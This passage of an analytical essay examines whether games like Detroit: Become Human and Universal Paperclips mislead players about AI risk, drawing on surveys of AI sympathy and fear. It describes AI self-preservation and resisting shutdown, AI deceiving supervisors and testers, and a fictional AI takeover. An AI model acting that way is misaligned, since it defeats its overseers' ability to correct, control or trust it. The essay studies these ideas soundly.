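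Some evidence suggests that AI stories at least come to mind for specialists. Harris searched 270 academic works on the moral consideration of artificial beings and found that 101 mentioned science fiction. Eighteen mentioned *Terminator*, and 19 mentioned *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play that introduced the word "robot" and ends with exploited robots revolting. But a work can mention a story without reasoning from it, and Harris notes that many of these stories serve only as familiar reference points.

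### Playing an AI with no grievance

*Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that Frank Lantz of New York University released in 2017, also puts the player in control of an AI, but it presents AI as a danger and has no characters to pity. The player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time, then sells the clips to pay for machines that make more. The AI improves itself, makes money on the stock market and buys out its competitors. It keeps its human supervisors happy with hundreds of millions in cash gifts until it is ready to release a fleet of "HypnoDrones" and take over. It then turns the Earth, and finally the universe, into paperclips.

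Lantz based the game on a thought experiment by Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI with a harmless-sounding goal destroys humanity because people are made of matter it can use. The thought experiment illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Humans in the game never mistreat the AI, and the player sees mainly buttons and rising numbers. Some of the probes the AI sends into space revolt against it, but they do so because their goals change, a process called "value drift", and not because of cruelty.

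Lantz has said that an addictive game lets people feel what it is like to be in the grip of an arbitrary goal. A player can wipe out humanity without hating anyone, just to get a little more wire for the next upgrade. Identifying with a character should make Kara's players more sympathetic to machines, but in Lantz's game it might make players more wary of them.

Players may not identify with the AI, though. The critic in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* felt less like an AI than like an amateur researcher lending a confined AI computing power to rehearse a possible extinction. About 450,000 people played in the first 11 days, but no study described here measured what any of them thought about AI before or after playing.

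Stories about AI risk can also mislead people. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paperclip story gives readers a common misconception about AI safety. In the version the essay retells, a man asks an AI to bring him as many paperclips as it can, and the AI takes him literally.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) questions that kind of plot using a much larger collection of stories. The researchers had a language model label why robots and AIs made bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction. The most common reason was misinterpreting instructions (14.8%), followed by conflicting goals (11.9%) and questionable risk assessment (11.3%). Modern language models' answers mostly differed from the fictional machines' choices and agreed with humans' answers. The researchers conclude that an AI prone to trivial misunderstandings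 is unlikely to become broadly powerful.

That is a good reason to doubt stories about literal-minded machines, but the danger they are meant to illustrate remains. An AI could understand perfectly what a person wants and still pursue something else, and it could also give the approved answer in a test. A player who learned from *Universal Paperclips* to watch only for misunderstandings would miss this, as would someone watching only for anger.

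The same figures also rebut part of the objection, because they show that science fiction as a whole includes dangers that don't depend on cruelty to the machine, such as misread instructions and conflicting goals. Someone who plays *Detroit* has probably encountered several such dangers in other stories.

### The other dangers in *Detroit*

Some threats in *Detroit* don't fit the summary "abuse makes androids dangerous." If the player keeps Connor obedient, for example, he goes on hunting deviants and can kill Markus or North. His handler, Amanda, then shows him the improved model that will replace him. According to WePC's *Detroit Become Human endings*, the news that he will be shut down doesn't affect him at all. Cobb adds that Connor can die eight times before his death becomes irreversible, because a new copy takes over the mission.

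This Connor is dangerous without suffering or resentment, as the first premise allows. But he is dangerous because he obeys his manufacturer, CyberLife, and his main targets are androids. The story is about people misusing an obedient machine rather than losing control of one. Many players also never see this story on a first playthrough. Most of the fans in Lagrange's survey had Connor spare Chloe the first time, which is a step away from the obedient route.

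Markus can threaten harm on a much larger scale. North may offer him the detonator for a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material, and he can use the threat to make the authorities spare the protesters. He can also set it off, and Gamer Guides' *Chapter 31 Battle for Detroit Markus* lists "Markus and North Watched Detroit Burn" as one outcome. A player who reaches this scene can't easily conclude that a machine with moral status must be harmless. But the game still explains the danger as a reaction to persecution.

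The best counterexample comes late in the game and only on some routes. If Connor has become deviant and the uprising succeeds, Amanda, who is herself an AI program, tells him that CyberLife planned for him to deviate and join the rebels, according to the Detroit: Become Human Wiki. On one path, she claims that the company engineered the whole revolution and now controls its leader. She then takes over Connor's body. Unless the player finds a way out of the virtual garden where she has trapped him, he shoots Markus or goes on to lead the androids while secretly obeying CyberLife.

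Cobb asks whether Connor was ever free or was just following his programming. This matters for the objection because the player has spent hours treating empathy and disobedience as signs of freedom, and Connor shows both while someone else can still control him. This is close to the worry that an AI's good behaviour may not reveal what it will do later, though Connor isn't faking and the hidden goals belong to a company. The game's writers spend only a few minutes on this threat, and an attentive player can end it by putting Connor's hand on a pedestal.

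The second premise is therefore too strong if "hides" means that *Detroit* offers no other source of danger, but it fairly describes the game's emphasis. Researchers could check this without recruiting players. Two people working separately would list every scene in which an android harms or threatens someone and record the cause: mistreatment, orders, outside control or a goal of its own. They could then use the game's flowcharts to weight each scene by the share of players who reach it. If mistreatment accounted for nearly all the weighted total, the critics would be right about the story most people see.

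### Goals that outlive their makers

*Nier* fits the objection less well. Aliens built the machine lifeforms to defeat an enemy. The machines came to doubt their programming and wiped out their creators, but kept the goal. Because total victory would leave them with no enemy and so no purpose, they hold back to keep the war going. The androids are in a similar position, since they fight for a humanity that died out long ago.

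The war in *NieR: Automata* resembles *Universal Paperclips* more than *Detroit*. Both armies keep pursuing a goal after it has stopped benefiting those who set it. Obedience is also dangerous, because 2B's real assignment is to kill 9S whenever he discovers the truth about humanity, and she does so repeatedly even though she cares about him. The writers explain much of this through feelings, such as the machines' fear of losing their purpose, so the game still links danger to an inner life, but the danger doesn't start with a mistreated machine.

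Understanding the enemy doesn't bring peace in *Nier* either. 9S can hear the machines' thoughts, yet he later wants to destroy them all. Pascal's village chooses peace, but a virus turns its inhabitants violent. In one ending, the threat from the machines' tower recedes because their network reconsiders its purpose and uses the tower to launch an ark instead of a weapon. A player looking for a lesson about safety would learn to pay attention to the goal at least as easily as to be kind.

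### A story need not be a forecast

Defenders of these games can also argue that accuracy about AI is the wrong standard for judging them. Isabella Hermann, quoted in doc.surf's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, thinks conscious machines in science fiction are often better understood as a reflection of wider social issues. If *Detroit* is about segregation, complaining that it gets AI wrong misses the point. David Cage, though, told an interviewer that people were free to see parallels with history, "But my story's about androids who want to be free," as Kotaku Australia reports.

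But Hermann, who makes that suggestion, also argues that such machines distract from the current risks of real AI. A story can succeed as allegory and still have this effect. Cage's studio also weakened the defence of the game as allegory by having Chloe tell players that it is not just a story but "our future." Such a forecast could mislead even about everyday risks. Ford told GamesRadar that he expected the threat to jobs to come mostly from self-driving vehicles, automated warehouses and software for office work, not from humanoid robots.

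*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) offers a more positive defence. It accepts that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but argues that fiction lets the public reason about such scenarios, dismiss unfounded fears, and consider fears that sound far-fetched. Yudkowsky would reply that the film has already determined which scenario people consider. *Detroit* could start a conversation about AI that a player would never otherwise have had, but base it on a misleading scenario.

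### What players would have to learn

The objection then depends on what players take away, which is the part with the least evidence. Answers to the question about technology as a threat to mankind did not change significantly after people played as Kara, but the question covered only whether there was a threat, not where it would come from.

Critics on the other side of the debate also blame fiction. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, argue that a century of robot-takeover stories has conditioned the public to fear AI. They think fiction makes people worry too much, whereas the objection to *Detroit* is that it makes people worry about the wrong thing. Both arguments hold only if audiences absorb a story's account of danger, which neither the speakers nor Yudkowsky measured.

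An experiment could test whether stories about android persons mislead people about AI danger by randomly assigning participants to play *Detroit*, *Universal Paperclips* or a game without AI. A week later, participants would read descriptions of several realistic AI systems and rate how dangerous each one was from 1 to 7. The descriptions would independently vary whether the system complains about its treatment and whether it hides information from its testers.

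Suppose the people who played the game without AI rate a complaining system one point more dangerous than a contented one, and a secretive system two points more dangerous than an open one. If *Detroit*'s players instead add two points for complaints and one for secrecy, they have learned to look for the wrong signs. Both groups could still give the same average rating across all the descriptions, so a general question about threat would miss the change. The researchers should also ask directly whether an AI that people always treated well would be safe, and record which route each *Detroit* player took. Players who saw the scene of Amanda's hidden control might give secrecy more weight than those who won a peaceful revolution without seeing it, but researchers would need to assign the routes at random to show that the scene caused the difference.

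## Do sympathy for AI and fear of AI compete?

A player could finish *Detroit* understanding how AI might become dangerous and still worry about it less, because the story has made them care about the machines instead. Crowding out is the claim that attention to AI personhood, or sympathy for it, reduces concern about AI risk. The claim has three versions, and each needs different evidence.

| Version | The claim | How a game could contribute | Tested with players? |
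|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Time spent on AI persons leaves less for AI risk | It gives people something else to think and talk about | No |
| Feelings | People who feel sorrier for AI become less afraid of it | It makes players fond of an android | Only in Boch's small Study 1 |
| Policy | Rights for AI make dangerous systems harder to restrict or switch off | It makes players more willing to support such rights | No |

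One version of the claim that sympathy and fear compete can be true without the others. For example, a parliament could spend a year debating robot rights even if none of its members became less afraid of AI. A player could also stop fearing AI and still not support any rights for it.

### Competition for attention

In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that a language model had developed subjective experience. Some critics called the claim a distraction from more pressing AI risks, according to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). Nobody appears to have tested whether talk of AI persons distracts people from those risks. The closest evidence concerns a different complaint, that warnings of human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

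Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI catastrophes, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those harms were.

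The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms, which should have fallen if the two worries competed, rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

One result suggested that reading about catastrophes distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophes rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction (*p* = 0.051). But the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

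*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, cites this result to support a general rule that one worry about AI rarely displaces another. The rule may not extend to AI personhood. Both sets of alarming headlines presented AI as a danger, so a reader frightened by one had some reason to believe the other. Kara's story gives a player no comparable reason to worry about AI escaping human control, so the experiments offer only an analogy.

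Ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a participant can give two harms the highest score. Critics who complain that one harm distracts from another are often thinking of settings where attention is limited, such as a newspaper's choice of lead story or a legislature's limited days in session.

The attention version is the least convincing of the three when applied to a game. Someone who spends 12 hours on *Detroit* would probably have spent them on another game rather than on reading about AI safety. The story might even lead them to read more about AI. The claim is more plausible for journalists and politicians, who have to choose between AI topics.

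### How common are sympathy and fear?

The American figures for 2021 and 2023 given earlier come from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a newer wave from November and December 2024. The researchers surveyed 1,099 adults who matched the national population and, for comparison, 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay study participants.

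| Measure | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for various kinds of AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Concern for how people treat sentient AI (1–7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Feeling threatened by AI (1–7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The moral concern measure has its own scale, so its averages are comparable only with each other. On the seven-point scales, the national sample was almost exactly neutral about the treatment of sentient AI and leaned toward feeling threatened. Support for a ban had risen from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. (The figure of 69% that Anthis and colleagues give for 2023 presumably comes from the other survey they ran that year.)

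The Prolific sample was less sympathetic to AI and less afraid of it, but if sympathy displaced fear, it should have been more afraid. Concern for AI and fear of it also rose together between 2021 and 2023. Neither comparison shows what causes what, since the Prolific sample was also more liberal and more used to AI. But both are some evidence against the idea that one feeling goes down whenever the other goes up.

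The difference between the samples also affects the experiments in this section. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, as did the researchers in the experiment with the digital assistant Corion. These participants probably began with less concern for AI, and less fear of it, than the average American.

### Do the same people feel both?

Averages can't show whether people who sympathise with AI are less afraid of it, but individual answers can help. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analyses such answers from 2,401 people surveyed in 2021 and 2023. Participants imagined a future in which sentient AI was widespread and rated how necessary it would be to campaign for AI rights. They also said whether they thought AI might harm them, other Americans and future generations.

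People who felt more threatened saw slightly less need for AI rights campaigns. The correlation was −0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one answer always falls as the other rises. If the answers follow bell curves, about 44% of people who feel more threatened than average see an above-average need for the campaigns, compared with 56% of those who feel less threatened. More sympathy goes with less fear here, but the link is so weak that many people must feel plenty of both.

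Political orientation explains little of this correlation. Conservatives felt more threatened and saw less need for campaigns, but controlling for political orientation only weakens the correlation to about −0.16. By comparison, the correlation between feeling threatened and supporting bans on sentient AI and similar technologies was 0.47.

The kind of threat people perceive also matters. The same paper describes earlier results from *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022). People who saw AI as a practical threat, such as to human survival, were less supportive of policies to protect its welfare. A moderate feeling that AI threatened human uniqueness was associated with more support for AI rights. *Detroit* could produce either feeling, since Markus's dirty bomb is a practical threat and Kara's devotion to Alice makes humans seem less unique.

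*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found that people who more often read or watched material about robots and AI scored higher on five of six measures of moral consideration. People who owned an AI or robotic device scored no differently from those who didn't. Stories might therefore affect moral views more than owning a device does, but people already sympathetic to AI may have sought out the material, and the question did not separate science fiction from news and academic papers.

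### Does a machine that feels seem safer?

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

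Going by those answers, a game that persuades players that machines could feel should make them more afraid of AI. But in the AIMS data, people who attributed more thoughts and feelings to current AI felt slightly less threatened by it (a correlation of −0.15). The two results are compatible because Dreksler and colleagues had each person compare two kinds of AI, while the correlation compares different people. Someone who chats with an AI every day may both see a mind in it and feel relaxed about it, so the correlation doesn't show how a person's fear would change if they came to believe that AI has feelings.

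The Corion experiments can test whether describing an AI differently changes people's attitudes, because Pauketat and colleagues randomly assigned the description that people read. Everyone also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. The table shows how calling Corion sentient changed attitudes to robots and AI in general. The *d* values for the two larger experiments are calculated from the published test results.

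| Number of people | Moral concern | Seeing AI as harmful | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.24 (just missed significance) | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 741 | 0.41 | No significant change | −0.15 |
| 1,451 | 0.28 | No significant change | No significant change |

The feelings version predicts that when moral concern rises, fear falls. In the experiments, moral concern rose, and fear either rose too or stayed about the same. The largest experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.17 standard deviations unlikely, so it would probably have detected a sizeable trade-off. This is the best evidence against the feelings version, although the participants read a page about an assistant rather than playing as an android for hours.

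Pauketat and colleagues suggest that fear rose only in the smallest experiment because people who read that Corion could feel also assumed that it could act independently. Descriptions of independence made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Participants in the two larger experiments were told whether Corion was independent, which left less room for that assumption. Kara both feels and acts on her own, so *Detroit* should increase fear slightly if it works like these descriptions. But players might not become more fearful, because Kara uses her independence to protect a child.

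Support for bans rose, fell and then did not change, which is harder to interpret. Reading that an AI can feel might lead some people to support a ban, so that nobody builds something they could mistreat, and others to oppose one as unfair to such beings. If both reactions are common, they would mostly cancel out.

Boch's Study 1 is the only test of the feelings version with players. It found no significant change in fear, but it was too small to rule out a moderate drop. Warmth and worry were both common in the answers to Chloe's questionnaire, but those answers can't show whether the game changed either feeling.

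### Would rights protect a dangerous AI?

The policy version doesn't require anyone to become less afraid. Someone could think an AI system is dangerous and still feel that switching it off would be wrong, or find that the law forbids it.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, and his student Eric Elmoznino made this argument in the journal *Science* in 2025. The philosopher Bradford Saad quotes them at length in *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

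1. Many people may come to believe that AI systems are conscious.
2. Some of them will want to give those systems a right to survive, or will build them with survival as a goal.
3. A capable system with that goal will try to prevent humans from switching it off, and may try to control or remove them.
4. If the law also protects its survival, humans will have less freedom to shut it down.

They compare the problem with nuclear disarmament, which is difficult even though nobody thinks the bombs have a right to exist. According to Landymore's *Drive to Survive*, Bengio told the *Guardian* that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down."

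The weakest premise is that moral or legal status would give an AI a right strong enough to prevent its shutdown. People have a right to life, yet the law allows killing in self-defence, and governments can confine someone who carries a dangerous disease. Saad argues that similar limits would apply to AI. Humans could take proportionate measures against a threat, though they might have to choose a milder one where it would work. He accepts that this could leave a smaller margin for error, and considers that another reason not to build powerful AI agents.

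Saad also distinguishes an AI's legal right to survive from a goal of surviving. An AI could acquire a dangerous goal of self-preservation without seeming conscious, so preventing it from seeming conscious would do little to solve that problem. People could also give a right to survive to an AI that has no such goal.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes the reply further, arguing that existing law already balances one party's rights against another's. It also argues that the law could govern the use of an off-switch through due process, the procedure a government must follow before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Shutting down an AI would then take more paperwork but still be legal. The paper adds that an advanced AI might cooperate less with people who could delete it at any time.

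The difficulty with this proposal is that a hearing is useful only if the system can't do serious harm before the hearing ends. A court could allow an emergency shutdown and hold the hearing afterwards, as long as the developer kept a copy of the system to restart. But the paper is about what the law could permit, and Bengio and Elmoznino are partly worried about what people would want. A public that pitied an AI might demand stronger protection than existing law provides.

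### Seeming conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is concerned about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that convince people they are conscious whether or not they are. Dreksler and colleagues quote him calling research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous." He thinks seeming conscious is enough to make people form attachments to AI and campaign for its rights, and that taking AI welfare seriously now would encourage this mistake, which is already likely.

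The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that welfare research encourages false belief. Such research could also show that a particular chatbot's expressions of fear are poor evidence of feeling. Saad adds that people who are wrongly confident that AI is *not* conscious could mistreat beings that matter morally. Dreksler and colleagues likewise list both mistakes as dangers.

*Detroit* is closer to Suleyman's worry than to welfare research, because an actress makes Kara look convincingly afraid and players don't have to examine how an AI works. Still, most people don't seem ready to grant an AI broad rights just because it is conscious. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, a strong majority of both the public and the researchers thought AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. Autonomy and civil and political rights, such as voting and free expression,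 were among the least popular items. On average, both groups wanted to be about 60% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration.

Survey answers about AI rights are opinions about hypothetical systems. Someone who would oppose AI rights in a survey might still object to the shutdown of an AI companion they have talked to for two years.

Support for bans depends heavily on how the question is worded and which answers are available. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public supported a government ban on AI with subjective experience and 41% opposed one, which means 43% of those who took a side supported it. The AIMS figure of 66% also leaves out people with no opinion, but the question was about a *global* ban on developing *sentience*. Such a large gap is a reason not to base an argument about crowding out on one survey question.

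Both sides of this dispute support building AI that seems and works more like a tool than like a conscious agent. Bengio and Elmoznino recommend it, and Saad supports it enthusiastically because such systems would be less likely to threaten people and less likely to be beings that people could wrong. He sees a possible alliance between those who fear AI and those who want to protect it. In the 2021 AIMS data, people who showed more moral consideration for sentient AI were neither more nor less likely to support restrictions on it.

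### Where safety and welfare conflict

The agreement covers systems that nobody has built yet. Once an AI that might have interests exists, protecting people from it can mean treating it badly. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that this tension is real, and *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) summarizes the problem. Many safety tests work by deceiving the model about its situation. For example, testers might tell an AI that engineers will replace it tomorrow and leave it a way to stop them. If the AI had interests, the test could wrong it, much as a similar test would wrong a person.

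The argument is that safety work involves deceiving, restricting and altering AI systems, that doing these things to a being with interests needs a justification, and that some AI systems may have interests. The last claim is the most uncertain. Even if it is true, it shows only that there is a moral reason against such work, which protecting millions of people could easily outweigh. Long, Sebo and Sims themselves recommend looking for measures that serve both AI safety and AI welfare.

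*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* proposes looking for states that influence an AI's behavior as distress or contentment would, whether or not the AI feels anything. If such a state made a system more likely to deceive its users, safety researchers would want to measure it even if they were certain the system was not conscious.

This depends on whether researchers can identify these states, which sceptics doubt, and on whether better states lead to safer behaviour. Relying on the second assumption is risky because a safety team could mistake a contented AI for a safe one. Critics fear that *Detroit*'s players might make the same mistake.

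### Rights as a way to keep the peace

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI a few rights could make humans safer, whether or not AI has moral status. These are the rights that let people do business with each other, namely the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

Simple game theory shows how this could work. Suppose humans and a powerful AI can each attack the other or keep the peace, where a human attack means shutting the AI down or changing its goals. If both keep the peace, each gets 3 points. If both attack, each gets 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4, and the opponent gets 0. Each side gets one more point by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3.

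Now suppose that both sides can trade under enforceable contracts, which adds 2 points each as long as both keep the peace. Mutual peace is then worth 5 points to each side, more than the 4 from a surprise attack, so neither side gains by attacking a partner it expects to stay peaceful. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too, since it gets 1 point instead of 0, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

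The weakest premise is that the AI would gain more from trading with humans than from taking what they have. In the example, if a successful attack were worth 6 points, the two sides would be back where they started. That could happen if the AI became so capable that human work was worth little to it. Humans would also have to convince the AI that they would keep the bargain, which is difficult if they can delete it at any time, so the proposal doesn't fully avoid the dispute over the off-switch.

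*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, includes a comment that makes a political case for giving AI contract, property and tort rights. It argues that humans have often mistreated other beings and are unlikely to accept rights for AI that require sacrifices unless humans benefit too. These rights might do both, by reducing the risk of human extinction and improving AI welfare. Another comment warns that concerns about safety and welfare are apt to conflict.

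Games about suffering androids seem poorly suited to building support for these rights. In the experiment by Lima and colleagues, examples of companies worked better than examples of past injustice. A player who pities Kara has a reason to want her safe from Todd, but nothing in her story shows why humans would be safer if she could own a house or sue her manufacturer.

*Detroit* could make AI harder to control through the law only if its players extended their sympathy to real systems, supported a right that could prevent a shutdown, and then influenced lawmakers. Boch's questions about the treatment and autonomy of androids did not require anyone to choose between an android's survival and human safety. A player who would never hurt Kara might still switch off a real AI that had lied to its testers.
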